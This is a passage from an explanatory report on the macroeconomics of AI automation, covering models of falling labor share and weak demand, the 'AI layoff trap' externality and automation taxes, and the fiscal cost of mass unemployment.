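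Imas nevertheless thinks output is unlikely to fall, partly because the labor share would have to decline a great deal. How far it would have to decline depends on *g*. With the 5 percent growth in Imas's own example, output would fall if the labor share dropped from 60 to just under 57 percent. The argument is much stronger if people buy much more when prices fall. If they spent the same amount on baseline consumption after a 30 percent price drop, they would buy 43 percent more, and output would fall only if the labor share dropped below about 37 percent.

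There are good reasons to expect a strong response. Imas points out that past generations never imagined air conditioning, video games or cosmetic surgery, and that AI could add personal companions or treatments that extend life. Wealthy owners might spend heavily on these. Demand for a single product is easier to satisfy than demand overall. The real price of artificial light fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People did not use 40,000 times as much light, but they spent the savings on other things.

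Imas also expects any decline in the labor share to be gradual, because people will keep an advantage in work that requires physical presence or trust, or where the law requires human judgment. Political pressure would probably lead to more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public wealth fund before output fell. On this view, weak demand would slow AI-driven growth but not reverse it. Imas adds that workers could be much worse off even if GDP kept growing.

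The model's most questionable simplification is that whatever owners do not spend disappears, when their savings can pay for new factories, houses or data centers. Imas therefore adds investment in a second version, in which the economy starts with an output of 100, including 15 of investment. After the labor share collapses, keeping output at 100 would require investment of more than 50. Firms may not find that many profitable projects, and those that expect weak sales also stop replacing equipment. If investment stays at 15 percent of the shrinking output, and baseline consumption stays at 23, output falls to 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37, which is lower than in the version without investment.

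Lower interest rates could encourage more investment, so the result also requires some limit on how far rates can fall. Imas assumes such a limit but does not model what a central bank would do.

### Fornaro and Wolf's model

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy with a central bank and firms that can invest. In their model, advances in AI increase the share of tasks that machines can do, and this share equals the capital share of national income. Workers own no assets and spend everything they earn. Owners, who represent roughly the richest tenth of the population, value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, so they save a larger share of their income as they grow richer.

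Fornaro and Wolf first suppose that the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed. Output is 100 and the capital share is 0.40, so workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. Workers spend all 60, owners consume about 11, and the other 29 is investment to replace worn-out capital, so all output is sold.

Automation then raises the capital share to 0.43. If output stayed at 100, owners would earn 43, but at an unchanged interest rate they would not consume and invest all of the extra 3. Firms could not sell everything they made, so they would cut production. That would reduce workers' income and spending, and production would fall further, until owners were again earning 40, the one level of income that they fully consume and invest. Since 40 is now 43 percent of the total, output must be 40/0.43, or 93. In general,

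new output / old output = old capital share / new capital share

A rise in the capital share of three percentage points therefore reduces output by 7 percent. Employment falls further, because machines now do more of the work that remains. Fornaro and Wolf's equations imply that

*L* = *Y*(1 − *J*)/*γ*ₗ × (*γ*ₖ/(*r* + *δ*))^(−*J*/(1 − *J*))

where *L* is employment relative to full employment, *Y* is output relative to its starting level and *J* is the capital share. The paper sets the productivity of labor, *γ*ₗ, at 0.5405 and that of capital, *γ*ₖ, at 0.2398. The real interest rate, *r*, is 5.5 percent, and capital wears out at a rate, *δ*, of 15 percent a year. With these values, employment ends about 13 percent below full. The last column below repeats the calculation for a capital share of 0.48, which Fornaro and Wolf do not examine.

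| | Capital share 0.40 | Capital share 0.43 | Capital share 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 53 | 43 |
| Owners' consumption | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Investment | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Output | 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Employment (100 = full) | 100 | 87 | 69 |

In this model, a capital share near 0.48 is enough to leave employment about 30 percent below full. Citadel Securities listed near-total replacement of human labor among the conditions for a lasting fall in demand, but in this model machines take over only 8 percent more of the tasks. Weak spending causes much of the remaining fall in employment. The employment figure measures total work, so it is not a forecast of the official unemployment rate.

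Investment does not change in the table because two effects cancel out. Firms want more machines for each unit they sell, but they expect to sell fewer units. The economy therefore never builds the capital it needs to benefit fully from automation. Calculated from the same parameters, with a capital share of 0.43 and no additional capital, potential output is only 0.6 percent above its starting level. If the central bank kept everyone employed, firms would invest more and potential output would eventually rise by 10 percent.

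Fornaro and Wolf call their parameters "highly speculative" and say they are not predicting a slump. They use a fixed interest rate as a benchmark for an economy in which policy does not respond. The workers in their model also have no savings or unemployment benefits, so spending falls as soon as wages do. Households in the US and Danish studies cut spending much less at first, which suggests that a real slump would develop more slowly. Faster growth could also make owners more willing to consume and invest, an effect that Fornaro and Wolf acknowledge but leave out.

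### Why the central bank might not prevent a slump

The same advance in AI produces a boom if the central bank aims for full employment and can achieve it. Investment rises first, as firms build the machines needed for automation. Workers initially consume less because their share of income drops before productivity has risen much. As capital accumulates, output grows enough to outweigh their smaller share, and their consumption ends up higher than before. The result therefore depends heavily on the interest rate, and Fornaro and Wolf identify two obstacles to setting it correctly.

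Inflation is a problem early on. When machines take over tasks, firms need fewer workers at the existing wage and will employ everyone only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall mainly because prices rise. With the paper's parameters, the real wage has to fall by about 2.2 percent in the first year, so prices must rise by about that much if pay stays constant in dollars.

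A central bank that refused to accept this inflation would have to keep interest rates higher and let employment fall. It could face fast productivity growth, rising prices and a weak job market at the same time. The conflict is temporary, because productivity catches up as capital accumulates and the pressure on prices fades. It is strongest for what economists call "so-so technologies", which replace workers without making production much cheaper.

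The zero lower bound becomes a problem after the investment boom, which raises the natural rate of interest while it lasts. Once firms have built most of the machines they want, workers' smaller share of income holds down consumption, and the natural rate falls below where it began. If it falls below the lowest rate the central bank can set, spending is too weak for full employment, and the central bank can do little to raise it by cutting rates. Economists call this a liquidity trap. Firms then invest less, which also reduces potential output.

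Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described a similar sequence in remarks that appear in MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*. She thought strong investment might have raised the neutral rate, another name for the natural rate, but that the rate could fall later if AI shifted income toward well-off consumers. Fornaro and Wolf cite research by Sophia Cho and John Williams that found the labor share and the natural rate have been correlated in the past, although this does not establish that one causes the other.

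The trap in Fornaro and Wolf's example is fairly easy to fall into because they start the real return on bonds at about 0.5 percent and do not let it go below zero, so the central bank can cut by only half a percentage point. Central banks can usually cut further. If people expect inflation of 2 percent, a nominal interest rate of zero means a real rate of minus 2 percent. An economy that began with higher interest rates would also have more room to cut. The example shows how automation could exhaust that room, but it does not show that this would happen in the United States.

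Cowen, who is skeptical of liquidity traps in general, writes that arguments for them need "a pretty miserable environment for investment and also consumption", and rapid progress in AI should create plenty of things worth buying and investing in. Fornaro and Wolf's model supports this in the early years, when investment is high. They disagree with Cowen about later years, because in their model the investment boom ends while workers' share of income stays low.

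### Low wages and too little saving

Output could also fall because people save too little. In *Robots Are Us*, which Imas summarizes, Seth Benzell and colleagues describe an economy in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. Some workers write software that helps produce goods, and others provide personal services that machines cannot. Young people's savings pay for the economy's physical capital.

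Suppose software starts to last longer before it needs replacing. At first, programmers earn more because their work stays useful, and the economy grows. But as old code accumulates, firms have less reason to pay for new code. Programmers move into services, which pushes down pay there. Young people with lower wages save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with and earns lower wages too.

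In one of Benzell and colleagues' simulations, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent and wages fall by 25 percent. The older generation, which already owns capital, gains at the expense of later generations. When people save much more of their income, the same technology makes everyone permanently better off.

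This process is too slow to explain a slump within a few years, since each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years. It also depends on workers doing the saving. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes instead that owners save more than workers, and gets the opposite result. The labor share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear for people, and at about 60 percent if new tasks balance automation. Output is slightly lower in the second case, because an economy that pays more to workers saves less and so accumulates less capital.

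More saving leads to more capital and higher output in both of these models, but to lower sales in Imas's model and in a liquidity trap. The outcome depends on whether firms invest the extra savings. If they do, a shift of income from workers to owners can raise output even as it makes workers poorer.

### The assumptions that decide the outcome

The outcome depends heavily on how owners use their additional income. In Imas's formula, spending a moderately larger share of it does not prevent a slump. If the labor share falls from 60 to 44 percent, baseline consumption grows by 5 percent and owners have an MPC of 0.2, output falls by 18 percent. With an owners' MPC of 0.5, and baseline consumption adjusted so that output still starts at 100, output falls by 15 percent. The improvement is small because the higher MPC also makes the multiplier larger. At 0.8, output falls by about 5 percent.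 Few wealthy people consume as freely as workers, but owners would have to come close to doing so to prevent a slump through consumption alone.

Investment is therefore more likely to fill the gap, at least for a while, and data center construction is already filling part of it. But firms invest to sell something later, and the models differ on who the buyers would be. On Imas's island there are none, because the owners already have all the fish and coconuts they want. In Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment case, workers eventually consume more than before, so new machines have a market. Owners could also become that market if AI created enough new products for them. A long investment boom is more plausible if either workers or owners are spending more by the time it ends.

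Whether the economy falls into a slump depends on interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf get a 7 percent fall in output by holding the real interest rate fixed. No central bank with a duty to support employment would deliberately do that for years. A slump is more plausible if rates are already low when the labor share falls, or if early inflation makes the central bank unwilling to cut them.

Falling prices can help or hurt, depending on whether the fall has already happened or is still expected. Krugman and Cowen argue that a fall that has already happened lets households buy more with the same income. Someone with no wage and few savings gains little from it, however. Expected falls are more dangerous if interest rates are at zero. When people expect prices to drop by 3 percent over the next year, cash earns a real return of 3 percent, and borrowing becomes expensive just when the economy needs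 more investment.

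## Why firms may keep replacing workers while their customers lose income

Most firms would gain little by slowing automation, even if they foresaw that it could shrink total sales. A firm that kept its workers would pay their full wages, but the workers' spending would mainly protect its rivals' sales.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, models this demand externality. In the model, firms know exactly how their layoffs affect total sales, but they still automate more than is good for their own profits.

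### What a single firm takes into account

The model has *N* identical firms in one sector, each with the same number of tasks. For each task, a worker costs *w* and AI costs *c*, so automation saves *s* = *w* − *c*. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income in the sector. Each automated task then reduces the sector's sales by

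*ℓ* = λ(1 − η)*w*

The *N* firms split total sales equally. When a firm automates a task, it keeps the whole saving, *s*. Total sales fall by *ℓ*, but the firm's own sales fall by only *ℓ*/*N*, and the other firms lose the rest.

Automation also gets more expensive as it proceeds. If a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs *k*α. The firm stops when this cost equals the saving minus its own lost sales:

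*k*α = *s* − *ℓ*/*N*

If all the firms decided together, they would count every lost sale and stop when

*k*α = *s* − *ℓ*

The difference between the two automation rates is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. It is zero for a monopolist, who bears all the lost sales, and grows with the number of competitors.

Layoffs by rivals reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it lays off its own workers, so they do not change its most profitable choice. Neither better forecasts nor a promise by rivals to limit layoffs would stop it from replacing workers. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, identifies this as Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which firms do what they must to survive but together undermine the conditions they all depend on. Unlike Marx, Falk and Tsoukalas think a well-designed tax could fix the problem.

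### A worked example

In the paper's main illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, the integration cost *k* equals the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of what they lose. If the wage is $100 per task, AI costs $30 and saves $70. The displaced worker is $70 worse off and would have spent half of that in the sector, so the sector loses $35 in sales.

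With many firms, each one's share of that $35 in lost sales is close to zero. Firms therefore keep automating until the next task costs $70 to integrate, which happens when 70 percent of tasks are automated. Together they would do best to stop at 35 percent, when the next task costs $35 to integrate. In the paper's example, seven firms each count $5 of lost sales and stop at 65 percent.

At 70 percent automation, firms earn the same as they did before anyone automated. Averaged over all its tasks, each firm saves $24.50 per task after integration costs but loses $24.50 in sales. If every firm had stopped at 35 percent, each would have earned about $6 more per task than at the start. But if only one firm stopped there while its many rivals went on to 70 percent, it would earn about $6 less per task than at the start, because it would lose the same sales as its rivals but save less.

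The outcome depends heavily on how much lost income displaced workers recover. The table applies the paper's formulas with many firms.

| Lost income recovered | Share of tasks firms automate | Share that maximizes joint profit | Change in profit per task at the rate firms choose | Change at the best joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | −$10.50 | +$2.00 |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | $0 | +$6.10 |
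| 80% | 70% | 60% | +$17.50 | +$18.00 |

When workers recover 80 percent, the gap shrinks from 35 percentage points to 10, and firms get nearly all the profit they could have had.

Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that excessive automation harms owners as well as workers, but they compare it with the best joint outcome. Owners can earn less than they would in that outcome and still be richer than before AI arrived. With many firms and some tasks still unautomated, owners' profits fall below their starting level only if the sales lost per automated task exceed half the cost saving. Very cheap AI makes that less likely by increasing the saving. The model therefore gives only conditional support to the claim that nobody would be insulated from the harm.

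The worst case for owners is AI that costs only slightly less than people. Suppose AI does a task for $70 that a worker does for $100, and firms can integrate it for free. Each automated task saves $30 but removes $35 of sales. With two firms, each bears only $17.50 of the loss from a task it automates, so both automate everything and end up $5 per task poorer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

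### Why a tax closes the gap and other remedies do not

Falk and Tsoukalas judge remedies by whether they change a firm's calculation about the next task. Applying their formulas to the seven-firm example gives these results:

| Remedy | Share of tasks firms automate | Share that maximizes joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
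| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms agree to act jointly | 50% at those four, 65% at the others | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 80% of lost income | 69% | 60% |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. Profit-sharing works slightly better because workers spend some of the money in the sector. But no firm would volunteer for it, since each dollar it gave away would bring back only about 7 cents in sales. Agreements between firms fail because each member gains by breaking them, and rivals cannot easily check how much a company has automated.

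The automation tax charges each firm for the sales other firms lose when it automates a task. With seven firms, the other six lose six-sevenths of the $35 in sales, so the tax is $30 per task. The firm pays it on each additional task it automates, so the tax directly affects whether it automates that task. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the costs they impose on others.

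In the model, an unemployment benefit reduces the sales lost when a worker is laid off, but a universal payment does not. If everyone receives $20, a worker's income falls from $120 to $50 after a layoff, instead of from $100 to $30. The worker still loses $70, and the sector still loses $35 in sales. If an extra $50 goes only to displaced workers instead, their income falls from $100 to $80 and the sector loses $10. Retraining that leads to better-paid work has the same effect as the benefit.

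A universal payment raises sales and living standards at every level of automation, and Falk and Tsoukalas recommend it as a complement to the tax. They caution that their result does not cover every basic-income design. In the model, the payment could slightly widen the gap, because higher profits attract new firms. With fourteen firms instead of seven, automation would rise from 65 to 67.5 percent. A government that cared mainly about household incomes could reasonably rank the remedies differently.

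The tax and severance pay also differ less than the paper suggests. Falk and Tsoukalas treat severance as something workers bargain for, and find that it narrows the gap without closing it. But if the law required employers to pay $35 for each automated task, firms in a crowded market would stop at 35 percent, just as they would under a $35 tax. There would still be a gap between that rate and the firms' best joint rate, because severance is a cost to the firms and lowers their best joint rate to 17.5 percent.

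In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, the basic-income advocate Santens (2026) accepted the case for an automation tax but rejected the paper's view of basic income. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a dividend for displaced workers. In the model, the shorter week and the dividend would reduce lost demand because workers would keep more of their income. Lower prices would help customers, but the model does not include that benefit.

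### Where the saved money goes

In Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. In an extension, they spend some. If integration were free, owners' spending would fully replace the lost sales once they spent a share *ℓ*/*s* of their profits there. In the example, this share is half, the same share that workers spend.

Owners' spending helps much less when integration costs rise as a firm automates more tasks. Seven firms whose owners spent half their profits in the sector would still automate 61 percent of tasks. The last tasks a firm automates cost almost as much to integrate as they save, so they add little profit for owners to spend, while the replaced workers lose their wages.

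But the accounting objection to "Ghost GDP" also applies to a single task, because money spent on integration goes to somebody. When there are many firms, the last task automated costs $30 for AI and $70 for integration, which together equal the $100 wage it replaces. The model treats none of this spending as income that returns to the sector. Some integration costs may be lost time, but others are payments to technicians, consultants and equipment makers. If the recipients of the full $100 spent more than 35 percent of it in the sector, they would replace the $35 of lost sales, and automating that task would no longer be excessive.

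Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model understates the problem because layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others. Lost wages do have this effect, but the money firms pay for AI and integration is also spent across sectors. The net effect depends on who receives that money and how much of it they spend.

### Output, wages and new work

The basic model also holds output fixed. It assumes AI does each task exactly as well as a person, so firms produce as much at 70 percent automation as at zero. When spending falls, prices fall, and buyers get the same goods for less money. The model measures harm in dollars of profit and wages and leaves out buyers' gains from lower prices. It can explain why firms replace too many workers, but explaining a slump with idle factories requires a model in which firms cut production, such as Fornaro and Wolf's.

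If AI produces more per task than a person, the gap widens. Each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but when all of them do, no firm's market share changes. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that lower prices would let people buy more, so this result does not mean better AI makes society poorer overall.

Falling wages could slow automation by making people cheaper to employ. If the wage in the example fell from $100 to $80, with AI and integration costs unchanged, firms in a crowded market would automate 50 percent of tasks instead of 70. The best joint rate would drop to 22 percent, leaving a gap of 28 points. If wages fell all the way to the cost of AI, automation would stop, but the people still working would earn very little.

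Early evidence suggests that wages have not yet adjusted in this way. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) studied Danish firms that first used AI in 2023, comparing each firm's employment with the path it was already on. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 percent further behind its earlier path than employment at firms that had not adopted AI. The adopters had hired fewer people, and wages had not responded. However, the shrinking firms employed too few workers to affect the whole economy. Wages might well fall if most employers cut hiring at once and applicants could not find jobs elsewhere.

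The model's most important number is probably the share of lost income that workers recover. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, that share would exceed 100 percent and the externality would reverse. Each firm's automation would then bring customers to its rivals, and firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because workers displaced in the past had large and lasting earnings losses. The Danish and US earnings studies support them, though mainly for the first years or decades after a layoff.

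Predictions about new work are very uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* describes a model with three possible long-run outcomes. In the first, nobody uses AI. In the second, some use of AI more than triples productivity but reduces employment by 23 percent, and half of that loss comes in the first five years. In the third, unlimited AI brings sustained growth with little effect on employment. The externality would be large in the second outcome and perhaps negligible in the third.

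Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing their model by looking for industries in which profits fall during mass layoffs, since cost-saving technology normally raises profits. They would start with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. Rising profits at a few early adopters would not refute the model, because those firms gain while their rivals still employ most of the customers. Layoffs are not yet large enough for a proper test, and the economists describe their result as a vulnerability, not an active crisis.

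### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Firms could also automate too quickly even without a shortage of customers. In the model in *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), the problem is the timing of workers' income. A worker whose occupation is automated earns less at first but expects to earn more after moving to another one. The worker would like to borrow against that later income, but lenders won't allow it. An extra $1,000 now would therefore be worth far more to this worker than to someone who could borrow freely.

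Firms ignore this difference because they compare present and future profits at the market interest rate. Slower automation would give displaced workers more income in the years when they need it most. Beraja and Zorzi find that a tax on automation can improve efficiency even if the government does not care about inequality.

They then fitted a fuller version of the model to US data, including the path of wages in different occupations since 1980. The best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the time needed to complete half of the transition to automation from 16 years to 22. The tax raises the welfare of workers in automated occupations by the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, for an overall gain of 0.20 percent.

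Cash payments are more effective here than in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Transfers large enough to solve the borrowing problem would also eliminate the need for the tax. But to give displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements, the government would have to pay the average affected worker about $20,000.

The borrowing problem is most serious when displacement is temporary, because people with no prospect of another good job have little future income to borrow against. If unemployment stayed near 30 percent for years and workers stopped expecting to recover, the borrowing argument for slowing automation would weaken and the argument based on lost customers would strengthen.

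### Competition among AI companies

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, more competition among firms that use AI makes the problem worse, but competition among the companies that sell AI has different effects. The economist Raghuram Rajan compared two possibilities in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* (2026). In one, a few dominant AI companies charge high prices, and they and their investors take most of the gains. In the other, AI companies sell similar products, and competition keeps prices low. The firms that use AI can then cut their own prices and expand production, which creates jobs elsewhere and makes displaced workers' savings go further. Rajan thinks current trends favor the second possibility, although office workers could lose many jobs in either.

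In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, *c* is the price of AI, so their example can show part of the difference between a dominant AI seller and competing sellers. If a dominant seller charged $90 for a task that costs $100 in wages, firms in a crowded market would automate 10 percent of tasks and end up $3 per task poorer than before AI. If competition drove the price down to $10, they would automate 90 percent and end up $9 per task richer. Cheaper AI is better for the firms' owners, but it displaces nine times as many workers.

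The calculation leaves out the jobs Rajan expects lower prices to create, because output in the model is fixed. Those jobs would make up for the additional layoffs only if customers bought much more as prices fell and firms needed people to produce the extra goods. If AI could do most of that work too, cheaper goods would still help households but would restore few of the lost wages.

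## Tax revenue and the cost of supporting the unemployed

Most governments take more tax from a dollar of wages than from a dollar of profit, and they pay benefits to people who lose their wages. Mass unemployment would therefore cut revenue and raise spending. Unlike in a depression, the lost income would still exist under automation, as profit or as lower prices, and public finances would depend on how much of it governments could tax.

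### How much revenue comes from wages

According to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026), the federal government collected $4,485 billion in the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year. Individual income tax supplied 53 percent of this, payroll taxes and other social insurance contributions 34 percent, and corporate income tax less than 7 percent.

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) attributes 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 to labor income. That figure is too high because it counts all individual income tax as tax on labor, including what people pay on dividends, capital gains and business profits. Withheld taxes, which come mostly out of paychecks, suggest a lower share. They made up $550 billion of the $741 billion collected in October and November 2025, or 74 percent (CBO, *Monthly Budget Review for November 2025*, 2025). The share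 is probably lower over a full year, because people pay much of the tax on investment income in April.

In Britain, income tax and national insurance, which resembles a payroll tax, made up 42 percent of tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Britain also raises a lot from value-added tax, a tax on consumption. The US federal government has no equivalent, and American consumption taxes go mainly to the states.

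Consumption taxes depend on wages indirectly. In the earlier example of 30 percent unemployment, households first cut their spending by 8.4 percent of national income. A tax that took 10 percent of that spending would lose revenue equal to about 0.8 percent of national income.

Local property tax revenue responds more slowly because it depends on assessed values, although lower house prices eventually reduce those too. AI can also raise property tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' tax burdens in 2025 partly because of its data centers, Fortune (2026) reported. But these gains go to places with data centers, which may not be the places that lose jobs. US state and local governments also have little time to adjust, because fiscal rules keep their operating budgets close to balance, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of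 Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

### The size of the gap

In the earlier example, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 30 percent removes wages equal to 15.6 percent of national income, and benefits replace 40 percent of the lost pay. Suppose also that the government takes 25 percent of wages in tax. In percent of national income:

- Lost tax revenue is 0.25 × 15.6, or 3.9.
- New benefits cost 0.40 × 15.6, or 6.2.

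The budget is worse off by 10.1. If all the lost wages became profit, a tax of about 65 percent on that extra profit would close the gap. This rate is the wage tax rate plus the share of pay that benefits replace. It would be the same whether unemployment rose by 5 points or by 50, because the gap and the extra profit grow in proportion.

A lower tax rate of 37 percent would be enough if benefits replaced only about 12 percent of lost wages, as the earlier estimate for the United States suggests, but displaced households would bear more of the loss themselves. The gap would grow to 15.2 percent of national income if the displaced workers had earned 50 percent more than average, and it would be larger still under a progressive income tax.

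Existing taxes would close only part of the gap. Dynan and colleagues assume that extra capital income going to the richest fifth of US households is taxed at about 15 percent. At that rate, taxes on the extra profit would raise 2.3 percent of national income, leaving a gap of 7.8 percent. A government could close the remaining gap by raising the tax rate on all profit, so it wouldn't have to work out which profits came from layoffs.

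The necessary tax rate depends heavily on how output changes. In the table below, people who keep their jobs earn the same as before, so the rest of any change in output goes to profit.

| Change in output | Change in profit, % of original national income | Tax on the extra profit that would close the gap | Tax on all profit that would close it, up from 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −26% (a depression without automation) | −10.4 | No extra profit to tax | 55% |
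| −13% | +2.6 | More than 100% | 38% |
| None | +15.6 | 65% | 29% |
| +10% | +25.6 | 40% | 25% |
| +35% | +50.6 | 20% | 18% |

If output grew by a third, a small tax increase would cover the gap. If output fell by more than about 5.5 percent, even all of the extra profit would not be enough. Output falls by 7 percent in Fornaro and Wolf's example of weak demand, so a fairly modest slump could turn a manageable fiscal problem into a severe one.

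The extra profit might also never appear. Price and Suresh point out that if many companies can use highly capable AI for little more than it costs to run, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, leaving little profit to tax. Falling prices would make the government's purchases cheaper, but its existing debt is fixed in dollars and would become harder to repay.

### Simulations of the public finances

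*Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, estimates how much extra economic growth wealthy countries would need to pay for higher unemployment. For each country, it multiplies a rise in unemployment of up to 20 percentage points by the benefit cost of each point. It then compares the growth needed with two forecasts of AI's contribution to growth, 0.1 percent and 1 percent a year for ten years. The table applies this method to five countries.

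| Country | Benefit cost per point of unemployment, % of GDP | Cost of 20 more points, % of GDP | Growth needed per year | Rise in unemployment that growth of 0.1% a year could fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.27 | 5.4 | 0.54% | 3.7 points |
| France | 0.18 | 3.6 | 0.36% | 5.6 points |
| Spain | 0.11 | 2.2 | 0.22% | 9.1 points |
| United States | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.08% | More than 20 points |
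| United Kingdom | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.04% | More than 20 points |

With growth of 1 percent a year, none of the countries studied ends up with a worse budget balance, even if unemployment rises by 20 percentage points. But the simulation counts only the cost of benefits. It assumes that revenue grows in line with GDP, so it leaves out the tax lost when income shifts from wages to more lightly taxed profit. The United States and Britain look resilient because they spend little on each unemployed person, so households bear more of the lost income.

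The method also appears to mix two units, measuring the cost of benefits in percent of GDP but the growth of revenue in percent of revenue. If a government collects a quarter of GDP in tax, roughly the US figure, 1 percent more output raises revenue by only 0.25 percent of GDP. The United States would then need growth of about 0.32 percent a year, four times the figure in the table. Even if Germany collected 40 percent of GDP, it would need growth of about 1.35 percent a year, more than the optimistic forecast.

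Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues also estimated the cost of paying a flat $1,000 a month to 10, 50 or 100 percent of the workforce, and found that the burden would be heaviest in countries with low GDP per person. At 30 percent unemployment, paying that amount to the 51 million unemployed Americans would cost about $610 billion a year, or 11 percent of federal receipts at their 2026 pace.

Dynan and colleagues projected US federal debt over 30 years. In their harshest scenario, annual productivity growth is 1 percentage point higher, unemployment ends up 2 points higher, and labor force participation ends up 4 points lower. All the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. Debt rises from 101 percent of GDP to about 126 percent, compared with 175 percent in the official projection. If some of the gain went to high earners' wages, the extra income would be taxed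 at 25.9 percent instead of 15 percent, and debt would fall to about 81 percent of GDP.

Faster growth therefore helps the budget even when capital gets all the gains, but mainly because spending lags behind GDP. In a milder scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower than projected, with 30 of those points coming from slower growth in spending relative to GDP and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt that lawmakers would let pensions and public services fall so far behind other incomes. With 30 percent unemployment, demands on public spending would be much greater than in any of their scenarios.

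The short-term gains also look small. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that the official projection for that year's deficit is $2.2 trillion.

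*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base would erode only if the labor share fell dramatically for many years. It considers such a fall unlikely because displaced workers would find other jobs. This is a good reason to doubt that unemployment would stay at 30 percent, but the transition would still be costly. Price and Suresh modeled AI displacing 10 percent of the workforce and found that the fiscal shock would resemble that of a recession even if those workers found jobs with similar pay.

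### Countries whose AI profits go abroad

When AI owned by a foreign company replaces a country's workers, the country can lose their wages while the profits go abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models this for a country such as Britain. In the simulation, British businesses pay the foreign company license fees worth about 13 percent of national output. They deduct the fees from their taxable profits, and competition removes most of the remaining profit, so corporate tax raises almost nothing. The foreign company uses its income to buy British assets and eventually owns 69 percent of the country's capital.

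| Policy | Revenue from capital, % of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No additional tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on license fees leaving the country | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and levy on AI revenue | 5.2 | 48% |

The fees exceed the 10.1 percent gap in the worked example, but the taxes in the table cover at most about half of it. The robot tax raises little because robots are ordinary equipment that earns a modest return, and most of the surplus comes from the AI model and its intellectual property.

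The company can reduce revenue from the levy by recording its income in a low-tax country, but not by moving servers abroad, because the levy applies to sales within the country. In a test that combined the taxes, making this income shifting easier cut revenue from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. The company might also supply less AI if its after-tax income fell. In one version, a moderate response of this kind leaves output about 22 percent lower than without the taxes.

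These amounts depend on an assumed markup, and leading AI companies still lose money. The ranking of the taxes is more reliable because it held across a wide range of markups. Tax treaties commonly cap taxes on cross-border royalties well below 30 percent, so a tax at that rate is not currently available.

A country that owns the AI can raise tax revenue from it more easily. In the model's version of the United States, the income from AI stays in the country, so the government can collect part of it through taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains. An AI transition could therefore leave the United States able to support its unemployed while countries that import AI struggle to do so.

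### Replacing taxes on wages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise from wages. If *α* is the capital share and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their work when take-home pay falls, the maximum as a share of output is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum revenue from taxing wages is 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, and 36 percent when the labor share is 44 percent, as in the worked example. It drops below 10 percent only when the labor share is about 10 percent. At 30 percent unemployment, taxes on wages could in theory still fund most of what governments do, but collecting the maximum would require a tax rate of about 82 percent.

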